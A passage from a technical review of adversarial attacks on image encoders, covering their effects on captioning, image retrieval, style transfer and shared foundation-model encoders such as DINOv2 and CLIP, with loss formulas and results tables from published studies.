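This is the margin from Carlini and Wagner's attack, applied to each word instead of to one class. A word's term in the loss stops falling once the desired word scores higher than every other word by at least κ, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. Further optimization can then focus on the words that are still wrong. The attack minimizes the sum of ‖δ‖₂², which keeps the perturbation small, and a constant times this loss.

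Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 COCO photographs to make Show-and-Tell produce captions it had written for other photographs. It produced the exact target caption 95.8% of the time. The perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 2.2, with colour values scaled from −1 to 1. For a 299 × 299 pixel input, that is a typical change of only about half a unit per colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

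Another version only requires the caption to include certain keywords, in any order. With one, two or three keywords, it succeeded for at least 96% of images. Given "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", it changed the caption for an image of a cake to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee." *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) instead fixes chosen words at chosen positions and lets the captioner fill in the rest.

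Ganeshan and colleagues included Show-and-Fool in their white-box test, where it lowered CIDEr to 10.80. FDA lowered it further, to 4.14, even though its objective contains no words. Show-and-Fool's main advantage is that it lets the attacker choose the caption.

The attack can also carry over to another captioner. Chen and colleagues tested their attacked images on Show-Attend-and-Tell, which has a separately fine-tuned encoder and reads a grid of features instead of one vector. They compared captions using METEOR, which measures word overlap and counts synonyms. With the strongest settings, the new captions scored 0.23 against the attacker's sentence and 0.11 against the captions of the clean photographs. The two captioners' sentences for clean photographs scored only 0.30 against each other, so a score of 0.23 suggests that most of the attack's effect survived. This required a perturbation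 about ten times as large as before.

An attacker doesn't need the language network at all. Aafaq and colleagues attack only the encoder, which is the situation they call "gray-box":

1. They choose a target photograph and record its features at the hidden layer that feeds the language network.
2. A generator network turns a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, which they scale and add to the source photograph.
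3. They compare the features of the result with the target's and train the generator to reduce the squared distance.
4. They give the attacked photograph to the captioner and compare its caption with the target photograph's caption.

On Show-and-Tell, this attack produced exactly the target's caption for 31.9% of images at the smallest budget, equivalent to about 6, and for 64.1% at the largest, about 38. A later comparison in the same work gives 66.7% for what appears to be the latter result. Show-and-Fool succeeds more often and with smaller perturbations, as expected of an attack that can use the language network's gradients.

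Aafaq and colleagues conclude that attacking a hidden layer works much better than attacking the classification layer, for which they cite success rates of 22.4% and 34.5% from Chen and colleagues. The classification-layer attacks were judged by an easier standard, since they needed to produce only one related word, while the hidden-layer attack needed to produce the whole sentence. Aafaq and colleagues also describe their attack as the first to work through the encoder alone, but Chaturvedi and Garain had done this two years earlier by starting from a blank image.

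Finally, Aafaq and colleagues tested whether a larger language network would help by comparing their two plain captioners, which had 512 and 2,048 hidden units. At the smallest budget, the attack lowered CIDEr from 77.0 to 23.6 for the smaller captioner and from 67.9 to 18.8 for the larger one, so the extra units gave no protection against corrupted features.

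## Does image retrieval still work with an attacked query?

Ganeshan and colleagues name image retrieval among the tasks that rely on deep features, but they didn't test it. Zheng and colleagues tested it with queries altered by three attacks on the classifier and one on the features, all with the same limits on pixel changes. Their first version, from 2018, covers two datasets, and the final version, published in 2023 as *U-Turn*, covers five. In both, the feature attack harmed retrieval more than the classifier attacks did.

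One of the two original datasets, Market-1501, contains photos of pedestrians taken by six cameras on a university campus, and the search has to find other photos of the same person. The other, CUB-200-2011, contains photos of 200 bird species. The network trains on 100 species and the search covers the other 100. In both datasets, the query belongs to a class that was not in the training data.

### Attacking a label that is wrong from the start

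A label attack needs a label, but the pedestrian network can only assign one of the 751 people it was trained on. For a new person, it predicts whoever looks most similar, perhaps someone else in a yellow shirt, and PGD-ML then removes the evidence for that other person. Zheng and colleagues argue that that evidence is a poor guide to what makes the query recognizable, that the least likely class is an equally arbitrary target, and that a label attack changes the retrieval features only indirectly.

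Their CIFAR-10 results suggest how a wrong label can misdirect an attack. An iterated attack on the predicted class lowered accuracy to 4.74% at a budget of 8, and accuracy stayed there at budgets of 12 and 16. The network had misclassified 6.86% of the clean images. For those images, the attack lowers the score of a wrong class, which can push the image into the right one. This probably explains the remaining 4.74% accuracy.

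The test doesn't isolate the effect of unseen classes, though. On CIFAR-10, where training and testing use the same classes, the feature attack has no clear advantage at changing the label, but that experiment also tests classification instead of retrieval. Searching for new photographs of the 751 people in the training set would show how much of the difference comes from the classes being unseen.

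### The opposite-direction attack

The feature attack of Zheng and colleagues, called the Opposite-Direction Feature Attack, doesn't use a label. If f(x) stands for the features of the clean query and f(x′) for those of the attacked one, it changes the pixels to minimize

J(x′) = ‖ f(x′)/‖f(x′)‖ + f(x)/‖f(x)‖ ‖²

Both vectors have length one after the division, so J equals 2 + 2cos(f(x′), f(x)). Minimizing J therefore minimizes the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked and clean queries. If J reached zero, the two feature vectors would point in opposite directions, and a photograph with a similarity of 0.9 to the clean query would have a similarity of −0.9 to the attacked one.

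An attack can turn a ResNet-50's pre-logit vector by at most 90 degrees, because the vector contains no negative values. That is still enough to ruin a search. After a 90-degree turn, a correct match that had a similarity of 0.9 can have at most 0.44, while a wrong photograph that started at 0.5 could rise as high as 0.87.

### Results for pedestrians and birds

Besides FGSM, Zheng and colleagues ran two iterated label attacks with the objectives of PGD-ML and PGD-LL. At a budget of 8, these attacks follow the same schedule as most of Ganeshan and colleagues' feature experiments, and the attacker has the exact network. The table gives Recall@1, the percentage of queries for which the first result is correct. The retained share, in brackets, uses a random ranking as its baseline, which would put a correct result first for about 0.1% of the pedestrians and 1% of the birds.

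| Attack | Pedestrians, budget 8 | Pedestrians, budget 16 | Birds, budget 8 | Birds, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.56 | 88.56 | 44.53 | 44.53 |
| FGSM | 38.75 (44%) | 8.49 (9%) | 20.93 (46%) | 8.74 (18%) |
| PGD-ML | 28.12 (32%) | 10.87 (12%) | 13.50 (29%) | 8.88 (18%) |
| PGD-LL | 29.90 (34%) | 4.87 (5%) | 18.48 (40%) | 9.60 (20%) |
| Opposite-direction | 11.02 (12%) | 0.68 (1%) | 7.95 (16%) | 1.81 (2%) |

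At a budget of 8, a label attack leaves pedestrian search with between 29% and 46% of its original Recall@1. The captioner kept 31% of its original CIDEr in the white-box test with PGD-ML at the same budget, but the two metrics measure such different things that the close agreement may be a coincidence. At a budget of 16, pedestrian search almost stops working under every attack.

Attacks on a classifier's output can also damage retrieval, but less than the opposite-direction attack does. At a budget of 8, attacks on the logits make the first result wrong for more than 60% of the pedestrian queries, although *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes such attacks as "only valid in classification tasks". At a budget of 16, the best label attack on the bird search still left a correct bird among the first ten results for 31.79% of queries.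 The opposite-direction attack left one for 8.76%, slightly below the 9.6% or so expected from picking ten birds at random.

The feature attack has no advantage at the smallest budget, 2, where it lowered Recall@1 for pedestrians only to 82.54, while PGD-ML lowered it to 81.06. This is probably because the attacked query begins as a copy of the clean one, so their similarity is already at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The formula that Zheng and colleagues give for the gradient omits the division by the vector's length, so it doesn't show that the gradient starts at zero. If their program computed the exact gradient, the first step went in an arbitrary direction, and the attack took only two or three steps at this budget.

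### A model that reads the body in parts

Zheng and colleagues also attacked a stronger pedestrian search model, published in 2018, that divides the image into horizontal stripes and describes each stripe separately. Without an attack, its Recall@1 is 92.70.

| Attack | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.17 | 73.16 | 37.11 |
| PGD-ML | 85.30 | 79.57 | 73.04 |
| PGD-LL | 86.67 | 81.77 | 72.51 |
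| Opposite-direction | 82.33 | 60.57 | 34.00 |

With a budget of 16, the two iterated label attacks leave nearly four fifths of the search intact, although on the ordinary ResNet-50 they left about a tenth or less. FGSM, a much cruder label attack, does almost as much damage as the feature attack. Without that result, the two iterated attacks would strongly support the claim that features survive label attacks.

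Zheng and colleagues don't explain why a single step should beat twenty. One possible reason is that repeated steps fit the perturbation too closely to the class scores. Something similar happens when attacks transfer between classifiers. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 it was computed on only half as often as the iterated version did, but it fooled VGG-16 more often (54.6% of images compared with 36.5%). A search that uses features instead of class scores might respond to the attack a little like a different network.

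The results on the ordinary ResNet-50 fit this idea. For both pedestrians and birds, PGD-ML does more damage than FGSM at budgets up to 12, but slightly less at 16. In the part-based model, FGSM already does more damage at a budget of 4. So the reversal occurs in both models, but the part-based design makes it happen at a smaller budget and much more strongly.

FGSM also changes the image more overall, because it moves every pixel value by the full budget, while the steps of an iterated attack partly cancel. The damage to the search might come more from heavy noise than from a well-aimed attack. Zheng and colleagues didn't test random changes of ±16, which would settle this. In a noise test on another part-based model, the score fell by only about three points, which makes this explanation less likely.

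The design of the model could matter too. If each stripe has its own classifier, an iterated attack may succeed by changing only a few stripes, so the search can still match the rest of the body. This is a guess, and the iterated attacks may also have failed on this model. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often each attack changed the predicted label. If it seldom did, the high Recall@1 is weak evidence about whether features survive a successful attack.

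How well a search survives a label attack therefore depends on the model, the attack and the attack's budget. Under PGD-ML, the retained share for the ordinary pedestrian model is 32% at a budget of 8 and 12% at a budget of 16. For the part-based model at a budget of 16, the retained share is 79% under PGD-ML but 40% under FGSM.

### Letting the search results vote

Searching for a particular person is hard because many people look alike. A search that only has to find the right kind of object is more forgiving, and Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, used one to protect a classifier. They attacked ImageNet photographs with ten steps of PGD on a ResNet-50 and then classified each attacked photograph as follows:

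1. Take its features from the first block of the network's last stage and compress them to 256 numbers.
2. Find the 50 images with the nearest features in a database of a billion photographs from a social media site, chosen by hashtags that match the ImageNet classes.
3. Look up the class probabilities that the same ResNet-50 gives to each of these 50 clean images.
4. Average the probabilities, giving more weight to images that the network classifies confidently, and choose the most probable class.

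The attack lowered the network's own accuracy from 76.1% to 3.8%. The vote was right for 46.2% of the attacked photographs and 68.1% of the clean ones, so it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. Its wrong answers were often close, such as "labrador" for a golden retriever. The size of the database hardly explains why the vote held up. With only the 1.28 million ImageNet training images, the vote was right less often, for 28.6% of the attacked photographs and 47.1% of the clean ones, but it still kept about 60% of its accuracy.

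Dubey and colleagues call this a gray-box test because the attacker didn't know about the search. But it is a white-box test of the features, because the search used the same network that PGD attacked, so poor transfer between networks can't explain the result. The researchers limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 6% of the image's, which for a photograph of ordinary brightness is a typical change of about 8 out of 255 per colour value.

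This is the best retrieval evidence in favour of Ganeshan and colleagues, but it comes from an easier test than pedestrian search. Any of a huge number of dog photographs counts as a good result for a dog, and a vote among 50 neighbours can be right even when many of them are wrong. The search also uses features from two blocks before the end of the encoder. When Dubey and colleagues tried four depths, earlier features lost less accuracy as the perturbation grew, while later ones were more accurate overall. Zheng and colleagues used the last features, which label attacks damage most.

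The vote can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Dubey and colleagues found the 50 neighbours of the clean photograph and changed its pixels to push its features away from theirs. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the same database as the defender. It worked better when the two databases had few images in common, so Dubey and colleagues suggest keeping the database secret. That may be too optimistic, because the opposite-direction attack needs only the encoder and the query, and they didn't test an attack of that kind.

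### How far a feature attack can go

A feature attack can do more than make the search fail. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, wanted people to be able to search for a private photograph without showing it to the search engine. They start from a harmless "carrier" picture, such as a flower, and change it until its features match those of the hidden target, such as a tower. If h stands for the features after scaling to length one, x_c for the carrier and x_t for the target, they minimize

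1 − h(x)·h(x_t) + λ‖x − x_c‖²

where a larger λ keeps the picture closer to the carrier. On a benchmark of Paris landmarks with AlexNet as the encoder, the real queries had an mAP of 41.3%, and the disguised flowers had the same.

The main experiments set λ to zero, so their changes aren't comparable with a budget of 8. Other experiments varied λ, using a version of the loss that matches how often each level of activation occurs in a channel. Converted to the usual scale, the average distortion at λ = 0 is a typical change of 34 per colour value. The similarity to the target was 0.990. A typical change of 13 gave a similarity of 0.956, and 7 gave 0.767. So changes about as large as those in the label attack experiments moved a flower's features most of the way to a landmark's.

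Such precise control is easily lost. Search engines resize images, and when the test system with a ResNet-18 encoder shrank them to a size the attack wasn't designed for, the mAP fell by 20.7 points from 49.7. Blurring the image during the attack reduced the drop to 11.9 points. On VGG-16, an encoder not used in the attack, the attack failed almost completely, with an mAP 47.4 points below the 54.0 of the real queries.

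An attack transfers more easily to other models when it only has to make the search fail. Zheng and colleagues computed opposite-direction queries on their ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16, then gave them to a separately trained DenseNet-121, which is also a convolutional network. DenseNet-121's Recall@1 dropped from 89.96 to 10.24.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN*, trained a network to produce the perturbation for any query in one pass. During training they penalized it if the attacked query's features weren't further from the original's than those of its most distant genuine match in the batch, by a fixed margin. Two further terms kept the picture close to the original and natural-looking. The training needs no class labels. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25, and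 compared the result with Gaussian noise of the same level:

| Search | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, ResNet-50 (first result correct) | 89.5% | 73.6% | 0.7% |
| Pedestrians, part-based MGN (first result correct) | 94.5% | 91.4% | 12.9% |
| Oxford landmarks, VGG-16 (mAP) | 84.9% | 84.7% | 9.3% |

Zhao and colleagues didn't include a label attack, so the table can't show whether one would have left more accuracy. But its noise column fills a gap in Zheng and colleagues' work. On a ResNet-50, pedestrian search loses about 16 points to noise at this level. It loses 50 to 60 points to a label attack with a third of the budget, so nearly all of that damage must come from the direction of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that MGN may have resisted better because it combines features of the whole body with features of its parts. MGN lost only three points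 to noise, which counts against noise as the explanation for FGSM's success on the other part-based model.

Newer encoders are no harder to attack through their features. CLIP is a widely used network that learned to match pictures with captions, so it can search for either one using the other. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks only CLIP's image encoder. When the query was an attacked photograph, the correct caption was missing from the first ten results 99.2% of the time. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* also attacks CLIP through images alone. When a caption was used to find its photograph, the attack's success rates were 99.4% and 98.9% on two datasets. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) applies the same approach to robots that locate themselves by image search.

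Training an encoder to resist attacks can reduce the damage. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) pushes a query's features as far as possible from their original position, using 100 steps and a budget of 4, then retrieves its nearest neighbours from a collection of everyday photographs. In the examples shown, a CLIP encoder trained this way still returned pictures of the right subject, while two other models built to judge image similarity did not.

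## Does style transfer still work on an attacked image?

Captioning and retrieval use the end of the encoder, where label attacks do the most damage. Style transfer uses earlier layers, so it should be affected less. Ganeshan and colleagues claim that PGD does not harm it at all, but their only evidence is example pictures. Later researchers measured how attacks affect style transfer because they wanted to stop people from copying artists' styles. Most of their attacks target features, so their results are only indirect evidence about the PGD claim.

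### Matching content and style

The original method, from *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, uses VGG-19 without the fully connected layers and works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record its activations P at conv4_2, the tenth convolutional layer.
2. Run the painting through the network and compute a Gram matrix A at each of five layers: conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1.
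3. Start with an image of white noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until its activations are close to P and its Gram matrices are close to A.

If F_ij is the activation of filter i at position j in the new image, the content loss is

L_content = ½ Σᵢⱼ (F_ij − P_ij)²

This loss compares the two images position by position, so it preserves the layout of the photograph. The style loss has to ignore layout, because nobody wants the painting's village to appear in the photograph. It uses the Gram matrix, which multiplies the activations of two filters at each position and adds up the results:

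G_ij = Σₖ F_ik F_jk

Suppose one filter responds to blue and another to swirls, and both have the activations (2, 0, 2, 0) at four positions. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 8. Moving the blue swirls elsewhere in the picture leaves it at 8, but if the swirls appear only where there is no blue, it drops to 0. The matrix therefore records which patterns occur together but not where they occur. For a layer with N filters and M positions, the style loss is

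E = (1 / 4N²M²) Σᵢⱼ (G_ij − A_ij)²

The method averages E over the five layers and minimizes α·L_content + β·L_style, where α and β are the weights on the photograph's content and the painting's style.

A label attack on the photograph will probably do little harm here. An attack's disturbance usually grows with depth, and VGG-19 has six more convolutional layers and two fully connected ones between conv4_2 and the class scores. This method fits the new image directly to the activations at conv4_2, so a small error in those activations remains a small error in the target.

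An attack on the painting could have a different effect. If it changes the activations from F to F + Δ, the Gram matrix changes by FΔᵀ + ΔFᵀ + ΔΔᵀ. The first two terms mostly average out when Δ is unrelated to the picture, and the third is small when Δ is small. But some attacks add a regular pattern, such as the faint diamond striping that Jetley and colleagues found for "frog". The Gram matrix measures texture, including patterns repeated across the canvas, so style transfer might copy such a pattern into the new image.

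### The example pictures

Ganeshan and colleagues attacked only the photograph, not the painting. They write that images attacked with PGD keep their structure completely and can be used for style transfer "without any loss in quality", while images attacked with FDA severely damage the result. They support this with pictures of a clean, a PGD-attacked and an FDA-attacked photograph after style transfer. They don't state the attack budget, score the results or report a study in which people compared them.

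The pictures make it plausible that the two attacks differ greatly in their effects, but they can't establish that PGD leaves the photograph's features undamaged. Style transfer is supposed to change colours and outlines, so moderate damage could easily be mistaken for brushwork. A few examples also can't show how often the method fails.

The style transfer pictures mostly repeat the finding from the feature inversions that Ganeshan and colleagues present elsewhere. Minimizing the content loss is the same task as feature inversion, with the style loss in place of the regularizer. One of the layers they invert in VGG-16 is conv4_2, the counterpart of the content layer in VGG-19. An attacked photograph that inverts well at that layer should therefore also work well as a content image.

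### Networks that repaint an image in one pass

The original method is slow because it runs the network forward and backward for every adjustment to the image. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, train a second network to repaint a photograph in one pass. During training, a fixed VGG-16 computes the content and style losses for each output, and these losses are used to update the new network's weights. After training, the VGG-16 is no longer needed. The new network handles only one style, but it is about a thousand times faster than the original method. *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) describes a similar design with the same gain in speed, and improves its results until they are comparable with those of the slow method.

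A style-transfer network outputs a picture, so there is no class score for a label attack to change. Ganeshan and colleagues therefore call it "infeasible" to attack one with PGD. FDA only has to strengthen or weaken activations, so they could run it on the network of Johnson and colleagues without changing the attack's objective. Their examples again show heavy damage. In the supplement, they also apply FDA to videos. They concede that a viewer may still like the style of the attacked videos, but the objects lose their edges and fine details. FDA seems to damage the content of the photograph more than the style applied to it.

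Style transfer networks have no label to attack, but PGD works with any objective that has a gradient, so "infeasible" is too strong. In *Neural Style Protection*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran PGD on three style transfer networks that work in one pass, changing the painting to push the final picture as far as possible from the original result. They measured the change with LPIPS, which is 0 for identical pictures. With a budget of 8, PGD reached 0.301 on AdaIN, 0.455 on AdaAttN and 0.722 on CAST.

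An attacker could still compute a label attack on an ordinary classifier and give the resulting image to the style transfer network of Johnson and colleagues. If that network then worked normally, the result would be little evidence about whether the classifier's features had survived, because the network has its own weights and never uses the classifier's features of the photograph. The attack might have failed to transfer. FDA's success on the same network shows that FDA can disrupt a network trained for another purpose, but not that label attacks leave a classifier's features intact.

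### Attacks that protect paintings

An artist who posts a painting online can't control which photographs people will combine with it, but can alter the painting first. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack*, call their method for doing so LAACA. Many newer style transfer methods represent style by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each filter's activations, so LAACA changes the painting x into x* to maximize

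J = Σ_l [ (μ_l(x) − μ_l(x*))² + (σ_l(x) − σ_l(x*))² ]

over four layers l of VGG-19, from the first to the ninth convolutional layer. According to an earlier experiment that they cite, the mean mostly controls colour and the standard deviation mostly controls texture. LAACA confines its changes to detailed parts of the painting, where they are harder to see. The search starts from slight random noise to avoid a gradient of zero.

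Guo and colleagues tested five style transfer methods on about 300 pairs of photographs and paintings. Their attack budget was 80, which is ten times the budget in most of the feature experiments and nearly a third of the colour range. They evaluated the results with three automatic scores rather than human ratings. They used LPIPS, SSIM and their own colour distance. SSIM measures structural similarity and is 1 for identical images. The colour distance compares how often each colour occurs in two pictures and how far apart the colours are.

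They also tested a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern designed to change a classifier's label on almost any image, with the same budget. This is a rare measurement of how a label attack affects style transfer. To validate their colour distance, they had already compared pictures made from the same photograph and two different paintings. The table shows those results alongside the attack results for EFDM, the style transfer method used in the validation. Each row compares a picture made from the original painting with one made after the attack or the switch to a different painting.

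| Change to the painting | SSIM | Colour distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAACA | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Replaced by another painting | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

LAACA changes the result about as much as using a different painting would, as measured by SSIM and LPIPS, and changes the colours about 60% as much. The universal perturbation causes about 44% of the colour change and 81% of the LPIPS change, so a label attack can alter the output of style transfer. Averaged across all five methods, the universal perturbation affects structure and colour about as much as LAACA does (SSIM of 0.351 vs. 0.336, colour distance of 0.136 vs. 0.141).

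This doesn't refute the claim about PGD, which concerned attacked photographs. At a budget of 80, the universal perturbation also changes the painting a great deal, with an SSIM of only 0.36 between the original and altered versions (0.61 for LAACA). A style transfer method that copies the style of a visibly patterned painting should produce a different picture. Guo and colleagues didn't test random noise at the same budget, so we can't tell how much of the damage depends on the perturbation's direction.

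LAACA also loses much of its effect when the image is blurred. A Gaussian blur reduced the average colour distance of the results from 0.141 to 0.076 and raised the SSIM from 0.336 to 0.521. Guo and colleagues consider this loss acceptable, but the blur removes nearly half of the colour change that the method was designed to cause. LAACA works better on abstract paintings than on realistic ones. They published the work in a journal in 2025 as *Artwork protection against unauthorized neural style transfer and aesthetic color distance metric*.

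### Random noise as a control

Li and colleagues supply the control that is missing from the LAACA experiments, and they use a budget of 8. Their method, NSP, also attacks the style features of the painting, but it combines the encoders of AdaIN, AdaAttN and CAST so that the protection doesn't depend on one of them. They made 10,000 pictures from 1,000 photographs and 300 paintings, then repeated the process with random noise on the paintings instead of NSP. These are the average LPIPS changes in the results:

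| Change to the painting | AdaIN | AdaAttN | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| Clipped Gaussian noise | 0.096 | 0.106 | 0.286 |
| NSP | 0.360 | 0.327 | 0.308 |

The Gaussian noise is a better control than the uniform noise. Li and colleagues drew it with a variance of 1 and then clipped it to ±8/255. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as that limit suggests, about 97% of the noise values end up at the limit, so nearly every colour value shifts by either +8/255 or −8/255 at random. Uniform noise typically changes a value by only 4.6/255.

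On AdaIN and AdaAttN, NSP changes the result more than three times as much as Gaussian noise does, so the direction of its perturbation matters. On CAST, random noise causes nearly as much change as NSP, so NSP's score of 0.308 is not strong evidence of damage to the style features. CAST is still more sensitive to some directions than others, since the attack aimed at its final picture reached 0.722.

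The encoder also matters. Li and colleagues tried NSP on two style transfer methods that weren't used to compute the perturbation. The LPIPS change was 0.307 on SANet, which uses the public VGG-19, and 0.135 on ArtFlow, which uses a different kind of network. They didn't test a label attack.

### Protection against image generators

People can now copy a style without a style transfer network by fine-tuning a text-to-image model on an artist's work and asking it for new pictures in that style. *StyleGuard* (2025) uses an objective much like LAACA's to prevent this. It computes the mean and variance of features from the generator's own image encoder or from CLIP, then pushes them away from those of the original painting and toward those of a painting in a very different style. It uses several encoders at once because the artist doesn't know which model the copier has.

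*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) compares StyleGuard with five other protection methods at budgets from 2 to 18, using the Stable Diffusion 2.1 generator. Its protection score is 0 if a model fine-tuned on the protected painting imitates the style as well as one fine-tuned on the original, and 1 if it does no better than a model without fine-tuning. The score is therefore roughly one minus the retained share. Five raters looked at generated pictures and chose the scores at which about 50% or 80% of the pictures no longer showed the style or were too distorted to use. Similar human judgments would provide a scale for the 2019 pictures, but these protection methods target generators, so their results can't show what a classifier attack does to VGG features.

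### How to test the claim properly

To test the claim about PGD directly, researchers would attack photographs on VGG-19 itself, to rule out poor transfer of the attack between networks, and confirm that the predicted labels had changed. They would then repaint the clean, PGD-attacked and FDA-attacked versions in the same styles, at attack budgets of perhaps 2, 4, 8 and 16, along with a version given random changes of the same size at each budget. Repainting the clean photograph twice from different white noise would show how much the results vary without an attack, and repainting an unrelated photograph would show what a complete loss of content looks like.

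Judging style transfer on an attacked image requires separate scores for content and style. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) scores edited images on how close their content is to the original and how well they match the requested style. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) measures style with the distance between Gram matrices and with CSD, which depends less on content. According to that paper, the CSD distance can also grow when the whole image changes, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that only the style was lost.

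The content score should come from a network other than VGG-19. The original method fits each new picture to the VGG-19 features of the attacked photograph, so a VGG-19 distance would largely repeat the distance between the inputs. The score could be large even when people saw the same hound in both pictures.

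## What happens when many tasks share one large pretrained encoder?

The encoders in the 2019 experiments learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Many developers now start from a larger encoder trained for general use, freeze its weights and attach a small head for each task. They often use DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, this way for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions, supplies the image features for the language model in PaliGemma.

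With DINOv2, a developer gets class scores by training a linear head, just as in a ResNet-50. CLIP can also classify images without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a hound", and the score of class k is

s_k = cos(f(x), g(p_k))

where f(x) is CLIP's embedding of the image, a single vector, and g(p_k) is its embedding of the sentence. If both vectors have length one, this is the linear layer z = Wf again, with the text embeddings as the rows of W. Searching for an image's caption uses the same formula, with captions in place of the class sentences. An attack on zero-shot classification and an attack on caption search therefore push the same vector, in directions that depend on text embeddings.

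Many language models that accept images use the vectors of individual image patches, usually from a layer near the end of the encoder, rather than the embedding that CLIP compares with text. An attack could ruin that embedding and still leave the patch vectors usable.

### A classification attack that spreads to segmentation

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues ran the most direct test of a label attack on a shared encoder in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They froze ViT-S, the smallest DINOv2 model, and trained two linear heads on PascalVOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. One head classifies the whole photograph and the other classifies each pixel.

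They compared three kinds of attack. The classification attack uses the class scores, and the segmentation attack uses the output of the segmentation head. The feature attack uses neither head and instead minimizes

L(z) = cos(z − μ, z₀ − μ)

where z stands for the features of the attacked image, z₀ for those of the clean image, and μ for the average features of a set of training images. Subtracting μ matters because the features of some encoders are not centred on zero. All images then share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar. The features can be the CLS token (the encoder's summary vector), the patch vectors or both.

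To compare the attacks fairly, Pulfer and colleagues gave them all the same overall strength, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared change to a colour value. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is calculated from the MSE, was set to 40 decibels. This corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 on the scale of 0 to 255. No single value could change by more than 8.

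| Attack | Classification accuracy, ViT-S | Segmentation mIoU, ViT-S | Classification accuracy, ViT-B | Segmentation mIoU, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Classification | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |
| Features, CLS token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Features, patch vectors | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

ViT-B is the next larger DINOv2 model. To express how far an attack spreads, Pulfer and colleagues define its relative efficiency on a task:

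η = 100 × (score under this attack − clean score) / (score under the task's own attack − clean score)

An η of 0% means that the attack does no harm, and 100% means that it does as much harm as an attack designed for the task. The measure was defined for feature attacks but was also calculated for attacks on the other task. For the classification attack's effect on segmentation, η is (19.8 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or 85%, in ViT-S and 93% in ViT-B.

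These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that attacks designed for one task have a limited effect on others. Pulfer and colleagues support this claim with the segmentation attack, which lowers classification accuracy by only a little more than half. But in ViT-S, the classification attack harms segmentation about as much as the feature attack on the CLS token does, and in ViT-B it does more harm.

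The result also looks like strong evidence against Ganeshan and colleagues' claim. A label attack with a typical change of under 3 removed three quarters of the segmentation score. The attack's direction must be responsible, because ordinary distortions lowered the score far less. JPEG compression at quality 50 left it at 81.2, and a heavy blur left it at 80.3.

However, mIoU does not count a correct outline if the class is wrong. If the head outlines a bus perfectly but labels every pixel "train", the score for "bus" is zero, and the score for "train" falls too. This seems to have happened in four of the six examples that Pulfer and colleagues show, where the classification attack left the predicted outlines nearly intact and changed only the class. In those four, the features had apparently kept the layout of the scene but lost the evidence for what the object was. In a fifth example, the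 predicted segmentation was almost unchanged.

The geometric argument predicts this for two heads that classify the same objects. The classification head's 20 rows span at most 20 dimensions of a space with at least 384. The segmentation head must also distinguish buses from trains, so it probably uses similar directions, and an attack along them causes errors in both heads. The design of the segmentation head may add to the effect. In the paper's experiments on transfer between encoders, this head receives a copy of the CLS token with every patch vector. If the DINOv2 test used the same design, a change to the CLS token would alter the head's input at every position, which could easily change the predicted class everywhere while leaving the outlines intact.

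Pulfer and colleagues don't report a segmentation score that ignores class names and only separates objects from background. Such a score would show whether the six examples are typical.

The segmentation attack spreads much less, and it is less clear why. It failed to change the predicted class in three of the six examples. One possible reason is that any wrong label for a pixel counts as success, so the attack can push different parts of the image toward different classes. Those pushes might partly cancel in a summary of the whole image.

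### What a feature attack does to the other tasks

Pulfer and colleagues tested retrieval, captioning and question answering only with feature attacks. For retrieval, they searched for photographs of Oxford landmarks. All the figures are for a PSNR of 40 decibels. The results for these three tasks show how much harm a perturbation of that size could do, but not how much a label attack would do.

| Task | Encoder | Clean | Feature attack |
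|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark search, medium difficulty (mAP) | DINOv2 ViT-S | 67.3 | 1.1 |
| Landmark search, medium difficulty (mAP) | DINOv2 ViT-G | 72.9 | 7.5 |
| Zero-shot classification (accuracy) | CLIP | 55.95 | 0.03 |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | SigLIP, in PaliGemma | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Yes/no questions (accuracy) | SigLIP, in PaliGemma | 95.9 | 76.0 |
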